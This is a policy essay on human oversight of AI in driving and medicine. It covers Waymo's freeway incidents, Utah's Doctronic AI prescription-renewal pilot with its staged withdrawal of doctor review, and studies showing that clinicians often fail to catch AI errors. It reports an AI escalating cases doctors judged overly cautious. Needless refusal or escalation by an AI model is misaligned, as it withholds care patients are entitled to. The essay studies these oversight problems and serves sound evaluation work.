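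Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides. The company had already issued a recall in June because cars were driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A software error of this kind differs from a human one because every car in the fleet can make it. A good update can correct every car at once, but the June recall evidently did not solve the problem. Keeping the cars off freeways protects road workers even if nobody has yet found the cause.

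### What the crash figures measure

Waymo has a strong argument that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. In his February letter to Markey, McNamara wrote that in their first 127 million driverless miles, the cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The comparison depends on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. McNamara says these drivers were in the same areas, which matters because a crowded city has more crashes per mile than an empty highway. McNamara does not explain in the letter how Waymo estimated the rate, but refers Markey to the company's public safety reports. Even if the estimate were twice the true rate, the cars would still have had 80% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

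There have still been too few deaths for a similar comparison. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, 127 million miles would be expected to produce one or two deaths, so one fatal crash more or less would greatly change the result.

The 90% figure also reflects the work of remote agents and Waymo's choice of where to operate, so it does not show how safe the cars would be without help or on roads they have rarely used. An average taken mostly over city streets can hide a serious problem in freeway construction zones, which make up a tiny part of the total distance.

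Many of the failures in this section would not appear in a crash rate because they involved no crash. These include the cars in the closed lanes, the car that passed the school bus, and those that blocked streets during the power cut. In Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting and drive it out of the way. Waymo said this took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A three-minute delay is usually a minor nuisance, but it could be fatal if the car is blocking an ambulance.

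### Who decides where the cars may go

The car should make split-second decisions, such as when to brake and how to steer, because neither a distracted supervisor nor a distant agent can make them reliably. Remote agents are useful when a car cannot interpret a scene, as long as it can wait safely and a wrong answer is unlikely to kill anyone. Neither the car nor the agent is in a position to decide whether driverless cars belong on freeways.

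Waymo should not make that decision alone either, because much of the risk falls on people who are not its customers. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride, road workers have no say in which cars drive past them. But a freeway ban could conceivably cause more injuries than it prevents, because it may send some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. A regulator can weigh the interests of passengers and workers, and can set conditions for particular roads instead of relying on one average for the whole fleet.

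Regulators need better information to oversee remote assistance well. They could require companies to report how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, how often agents answer wrongly, and how often cars block emergency crews or enter closed roads. According to Senator Ed Markey's office, the US has no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many agents to employ and how quickly they must reply.

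## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

A patient with a week of pills left can usually wait a day for a prescription renewal, so a clinician normally has time to authorise each one. Utah is testing whether some patients can safely get renewals without that authorisation. Since December 2025, an AI system made by the company Doctronic has handled renewals there for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors still approve each renewal, but the plan is for them to check less as evidence of safety builds up.

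Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. Its terms for Doctronic appear in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The prescription renewal service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

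The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The state has since removed two of them, a heart rhythm drug and a headache medicine. Doctronic's system may renew the rest for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers.

### From request to pharmacy

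Suppose a 58-year-old woman in rural Utah has run out of refills of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, where she learns that she is dealing with AI. An outside company checks her identity, and she uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The program reads the label and checks that the name on it is hers. The service costs $4 per refill, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

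The program then looks up her recent prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that pharmacies and clinics use to share them. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends her request to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed any side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.

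The program compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal looks appropriate, it prepares a prescription, which for now a doctor has to approve before it goes to her pharmacy. It escalates the request if her answers conflict, the case is complex or the drug may be causing a problem. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the prescription came from an AI system, can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

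### Withdrawing the doctors in stages

The plan has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Originally the first 250 patients; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medications | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the system has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

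In phase one, the doctor is in the loop. In phase two, a doctor who reads the case the same afternoon may still have time to phone the patient before she has taken many of the pills. In phase three, doctors are over the loop unless the system, a patient or a pharmacist escalates a case. A monthly review of a 30-day renewal may come after the patient has taken the last pill, so it mainly protects later patients.

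According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medications can leave phase one only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state must also approve the move. The state has changed the rule since the agreement was signed, and other accounts of phase one differ. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in the journal JAMA Health Forum, describes a review of the first 250 patients, and the signed agreement supports this version. MedBound Times reported that the review covered the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

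Counting each drug group separately is an improvement, because under a single count, 250 renewals of vitamins and blood pressure pills could have ended prior review for blood thinners, even if doctors had seen hardly any requests for blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in phase one.

Sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three. The state's published changes do not alter this.

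The pilot was still in phase one according to the latest reports, including one from Fierce Healthcare seven months after the January announcement. Doctronic tells patients in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that a doctor does not need to approve each renewal, which describes the later phases. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

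### The first five months

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The company's founders helped write the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give them as percentages. For every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

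| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System proposed renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| System proposed renewal; the first doctor wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| System proposed renewal, and neither doctor accepted it as it stood | 2 |
| System escalated the request | 28 |

The first doctor accepted 91% of the 72 proposed renewals, and the first or second doctor accepted 97%. Doctors considered 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If all 28 escalations were clinical, those percentages represent about 19 and nine escalations.

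The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. That review could only raise the agreement rate. If the system and the first doctor made the same mistake, the renewal would count as a success.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, the doctor could easily miss it too. Alan Smith, chair of the Utah Medical Board, raised this concern in the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Doctors who see an AI's recommendation before they decide may also accept a wrong one.

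The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark because doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a patient needs a blood test before a renewal. But it doesn't establish that a decision was correct, since two doctors who read the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

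In March, the JAMA Health Forum critique objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The evaluation would be most informative if outside doctors judged a random sample of requests using patients' full medical records, without knowing what the system or the first doctor had decided.

### What 250 cases can prove

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

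Suppose doctors review 250 cases and find no serious errors. This would be encouraging, but it would not show that serious errors are rare. If each renewal has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 250 renewals, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. A system that made serious errors at that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 250 renewals.

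The limit matters more once the system handles large numbers of people. The last column below assumes 50,000 renewals.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors in 50,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one, original rule) | 1.2% | 600 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two, original rule) | 0.24% | 120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, but a state that stops prior review after 250 cases has not ruled out hundreds of serious errors. Counting by group lowers only the overall limit. After 2,250 cases without a serious error across nine groups, that limit would be 0.13%, but the limit for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2%.

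Even these limits may be too low, because they assume doctors recognise every serious error. If doctors notice only half of them, 250 cases in which they found none are consistent with a true rate of 2.4%. The calculation also treats the cases as independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come straight back to renew a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. Early users may also be healthier than later ones.

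Evidence would accumulate slowly in phase three. If Doctronic handled 50,000 renewals a year, its doctors would review 2,500 to 5,000 of them annually and would need six to 12 years to review 30,000. Reviewing every renewal would be faster but hard to pay for out of a $4 fee. At a hypothetical rate of $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up the fee.

### Harm that nobody traces to the renewal

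Suppose the woman's kidneys have been slowly failing since her last blood test. Lisinopril leaves the body through the kidneys, so her usual dose may now be too strong. She feels well and gets 90 more days of pills. Two months later she faints, breaks her hip and goes to a hospital where nobody has heard of Doctronic. Doctronic may have received no information about her during those two months, a period in which an insulin pump would have received about 17,000 glucose readings.

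The agreement requires the company to report harm to patients only if the company learns of it. The company can easily measure whether doctors agree with the system, how quickly prescriptions reach the pharmacy and whether customers are satisfied, but none of these would reveal the problem. The woman might have given the service the highest rating on the day of her renewal. Even a doctor who reviewed her request would probably have approved it without the missing blood test.

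The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged much of this in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts can show what a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. A clinic's records might show that someone on an antidepressant now has bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. The office conceded that this kind of information matters most in long-term treatment, the kind for which Doctronic renews prescriptions.

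The office decided not to require access to clinic records, because a strict rule could shut out many of the about 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline.

The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. This is only partly convincing, because the list includes metformin and statins, which the memo gives as examples of drugs for which lab results are relevant.

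The memo's proposed limits for riskier drugs are more useful because they can prevent harm that a later review might never detect. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the system would ask about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current lab results on file.

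### The demand for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises on the licensing of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that at every refill a clinician must check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right, and that without these checks patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also rejected the idea that renewals are a low-risk administrative task.

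The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board ratified the letter at its May meeting, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

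The state's reply is a reasonable answer to the call for immediate suspension, but a weak defence of the later phases because it relies on the review that those phases remove.

The board's argument has a weakness too, since ordinary renewals are often less careful than the reassessment it describes. According to the state's memo, clinicians covering for a colleague often approve a queue of refill requests without paying much attention to each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The AI should be compared with current practice, although a pharmacist who knows the patient may notice things that would not come up in a text conversation.

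Supporters of the pilot point out that going without medicine is also dangerous. The memo cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a quicker renewal does little for them. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

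Easier renewals could also remove a reason to see a doctor. Stanford Law School notes that doctors use a prescription's expiry to bring patients in for a check-up, where they may find an unrelated health problem. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times the system can renew a drug before the patient has an appointment.

Responsibility becomes less clear as doctors become less involved. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but after phase one that doctor may not have read it before it goes out. The state's FAQ says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", yet the state promises in the agreement not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled.

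Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service had denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The state now bars companies in these pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry insurance or self-insure.

### Approvals and refusals

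A renewal system can err by renewing a drug that the patient should stop or by withholding one that the patient needs. In Utah, after phase one, the system may approve a renewal by itself, but it must pass the case to a doctor if it finds a clinical reason not to renew.

This rule does not cover cases where the program cannot confirm who the patient is or read the prescription. Under the agreement, the patient then gets only an apology and an email address for technical support. A woman whose pill bottle still shows her maiden name might have to go without her medicine, and no doctor would hear about it.

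California makes a similar distinction for health insurers. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to help assess whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or reduce care on those grounds. The law does not require a clinician for approvals.

The distinction makes sense for insurance, where a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial saves it money and may harm the patient. With renewals, either mistake can harm the patient. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can endanger someone who has internal bleeding, and wrongly refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke.

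Doctronic's financial incentives also differ from an insurer's. It earns a fee for a renewal, while an escalation takes up a doctor's time. The state says it writes these agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but the doctor still costs money. Requiring a doctor for refusals therefore guards against wrong refusals, which Doctronic has less financial reason to make than wrong approvals. Preventing wrong approvals requires separate safeguards, and each new phase removes some of them.

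Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations its doctors found overly cautious. According to TechTarget, however, the state described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet. That seems right, since an unnecessary escalation may take only a few minutes of a doctor's time and delay the renewal by a day. Looser rules that avoided the nine unnecessary escalations in every 100 requests might also prevent some of the 19 that doctors considered appropriate.

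### The pilots that followed

Utah has approved more pilots without waiting for Doctronic's to finish. Legion Health has one for mental health medication. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more that the state had added by October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither had started. The third, Nolla Health, can issue first prescriptions for acne. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

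Nolla's doctors approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. They review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them, and later check a weekly sample. Even if the doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

Nolla's pilot is probably the safer of the two, even though it starts treatments rather than renewing them. Its system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient will usually notice within days and can stop using it. A 3% rate of sore skin is much easier to accept than a 1.2% rate of serious bleeding. The worse danger is that the system mistakes something else, such as a skin cancer, for acne.

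Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, which could require permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. In practice, the state therefore decides how quickly doctors can withdraw from the process.

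The state says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm, yet it has set the same threshold of 250 prescriptions for every group of drugs Doctronic renews. That threshold may be enough for allergy tablets, but doctors should keep approving each renewal of blood thinners until outside reviewers have checked thousands of them and compared them with hospital records.

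## Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis

The doctors who review prescription renewals in Utah mostly see what the AI has gathered, so they usually miss any fact it didn't collect. Hospitals have the same problem when they ask a doctor to confirm an AI's reading of a scan or a heart recording. Unlike an employee in a test car, the doctor is qualified and has time to look before anyone acts. But the check still depends on whether the doctor can tell that the AI is wrong by looking at its answer.

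The doctor's check is important because a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for a long time. A missed heart attack may become apparent within hours, but a missed tumour can take two years. Either mistake harms the patient, and the doctor who approved the diagnosis may never hear about it.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a program labels heart recordings "normal" or "abnormal", and a doctor can overturn the label. Let a be the share of the program's labels that are right, c the share of its wrong labels that the doctor corrects (the catch rate), and f the share of its right labels that the doctor wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the two together is

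a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c.

This is better than the program alone only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f, or

c / f > a / (1 − a).

The more accurate a program is, the easier it is for a doctor who checks its labels to do net harm. If the program is right 60% of the time, the doctor's changes fix more errors than they introduce only if the doctor is more than 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. At 90% accuracy the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times.

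Suppose a doctor hears the same recording as the program, would be right 80% of the time alone, and always goes with that judgment. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, the doctor corrects 80% of its wrong labels but also overturns 20% of its right ones. With that ratio of four, the doctor raises the accuracy of the 60% program but lowers that of the 90% program, in both cases to 80%.

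If the doctor instead overturns a label only after examining the patient and finding something the recording did not contain, this might correct just 30% of the wrong labels but spoil only 1% of the right ones. The program and the doctor together would then be right 92.1% of the time, compared with 90% for the program alone. The doctor intervenes far less often but is much more useful, because the examination supplies information that the program lacks. Greater skill at reading the recording would also help, provided the doctor is good at the cases the program gets wrong.

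### A program that slowly failed

For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

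The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Even at the start they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. To reach 81% they must have rejected roughly a tenth to a fifth of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings. Each had only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overruled the AI, and their catch rate was therefore 58%. That is far above the 13.6% for the testers who approved a coding agent's commands, but guessing at random would have caught 50% of the errors.

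Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help because people who have already committed to an answer should be less easily swayed by the AI. On the last ten recordings, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

This result is more worrying because the participants' unassisted answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning, so they often had the right answer and then gave it up. Their steady accuracy also makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Being told about the 96% may have encouraged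 this self-doubt.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

A real program's accuracy would seldom fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor with a stethoscope could also see whether the patient was short of breath. For the last ten recordings, the researchers played mismatched sound and pictures as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may have confused people as well as warned them. But a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice, and clinics are busier than the quiet room where participants listened on good headphones.

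### When recoveries contradict the label

Doctors in ordinary practice can see how their patients do, which might teach them when to distrust an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw, one at a time, 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered.

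The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. But the doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. For each doctor, about ten more patients with the unfavourable label went without a drug that worked, and roughly five fewer recovered as a result.

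In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the rest. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and their ratings averaged 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both. They had the evidence to see this, because the average doctor left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover.

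The first experiment asked doctors about their views of AI, and those who thought well of it were no more likely to follow the labels than those who did not. A more likely explanation is that people use a treatment where they expect it to work and then credit it with the recoveries. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public.

In this artificial task, the doctors could not examine anyone or read a medical history, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so many may have assumed that it had. They were also recruited from a survey website, where they described themselves as doctors. Even so, they got faster and clearer feedback than almost any doctor gets in practice, and it did not correct the error.

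### How far experience helps

Skill offers some protection against automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

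When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82% to 46%, so even they got more than half wrong. The AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept, so these figures show how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often they would get one.

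Chatbots might be even more persuasive because they explain their answers fluently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The study found that polished but wrong explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, though they still had some.

The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 doctors took 20 hours of instruction on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

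*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, points out that junior doctors gain the most from a correct alert and can be harmed the most by a wrong one. If a hospital reserves the tool for senior staff, it loses much of the benefit, but trainees are the least able to reject the tool's errors.

Doctors also reject correct AI diagnoses. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without help, the cardiologists misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. An AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. With its help, the cardiologists worked faster and agreed with each other more, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most errors involved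 a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is misleadingly low, and the cardiologists kept making them even when the AI indicated the correct diagnosis.

### One radiologist or two

In all these experiments, the doctor saw the AI's answer and had to decide whether to believe it. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an arrangement that depends much less on that decision. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, but radiologists are scarce. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

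*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers, then followed them for two years. The table also includes earlier results on cancers found and workload, taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

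| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work for radiologists | 44% less | – |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers, are the best measure of what screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the AI arrangement was not more than 20% worse, and it did, because the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

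Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a 29% rise, but the number that appeared in the next two years fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would otherwise have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never caused trouble. The European panel thinks finding most of them was a real benefit, because they were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die.

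If every reading takes the same time, a 44% reduction in work means that about 88% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist. This is a form of escalation, since the AI decides which cases get more human attention. Unlike the escalation of a doubtful prescription renewal, it still has a person read every image. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, one radiologist reads it instead of two.

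That loss is real but limited. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied MASAI's version of the AI to past mammograms from Norway. The AI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader. It also gave the top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. The AI apparently responds to signs that people overlook, while people find some cancers that it scores as low risk, so combining them is more useful than combining two readers with the same weaknesses.

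MASAI's results support having one radiologist, instead of two, read low-risk mammograms. The trial did not test what happens when nobody reads them.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI to check its clinicians' work rather than the other way around. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no doctor to consult. In a tool called AI Consult, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow with advice on a small problem, or red to warn of a serious one.

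Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The AI had flagged a number in the notes whose importance she had missed, but it could not listen to his chest.

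In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cases add up to better health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that did not clear up.

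Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics (one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other), so the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They estimated that the tool's true effect was between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The trial did not show that patients benefited, but it makes a large benefit or many extra failures unlikely.

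Independent reviewers who read notes from 2,000 visits found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often when the officer had used the tool. The tool cost four cents a patient and did not lengthen visits. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. A study of 10,000 patients could therefore miss a benefit large enough to justify the tool's cost.

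The way the officers handled red warnings may partly explain why their notes improved but patients' health did not change. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the warnings and considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed 195 in full and 573 in part, and ignored 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers, who see five or six patients an hour, left much sound advice unused, so automation bias was evidently not the main problem here.

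This arrangement still has an advantage over asking a person to check the AI. The officer talks to the patient and forms a plan first, so following a poor suggestion from the AI would mean abandoning an existing plan. If the AI misses something, the patient is usually no worse off than without it. The exception is when a green signal wrongly reassures the officer, which could happen if the officer leaves a symptom out of the notes.

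### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, analyzes 106 experiments from many fields and is the broadest evidence on such pairings. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Combining them worked less well for tasks that involved a decision, as diagnosis does, than for tasks that involved creating something.

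The inequality for overturning a label suggests why. People who are better than the AI at a task can often tell which of its answers to reject, but people who are worse have little basis for choosing, and every right answer they reject lowers accuracy. The magazine Medical Economics reports the same conclusion for medicine, that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone, adding a doctor tends to make results worse. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical.

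Later work has mostly qualified this finding rather than overturned it. Vinas and colleagues note that studies that found people and AI did better together mostly used AI with low error rates, so they provide little evidence of what happens when the AI is wrong. According to the pneumothorax study, reviews of decision support in medicine conclude that its effect depends heavily on the system, the setting and how staff use it, and that much of the evidence is methodologically weak. In the same study, emergency specialists improved by about 43 points on subtle cases when an AI acted as second reader.

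MASAI does not contradict the 2024 analysis either, because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and never measured how the AI would have done alone. A hospital needs MASAI's comparison if it has no intention of letting the AI work alone, and the 2024 analysis if it is considering that.

### When the machine is more accurate

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that discuss a case much as a panel of doctors would. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36%. For more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives scores of 80% for the system and 47% for doctors.

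Out of 100 of the hard cases, the system would get 83 right and 17 wrong. If one of those generalists reviewed its answers and still had a 36% chance of solving the cases it got wrong, the doctor could correct about six of the 17. The real number is probably lower, since cases that defeat the system are likely to be hard for people too. Even with six corrections, the review would do net harm if the doctor also overturned more than six of the 83 right answers, or about 7%. The participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected at least a tenth of an accurate program's correct answers.

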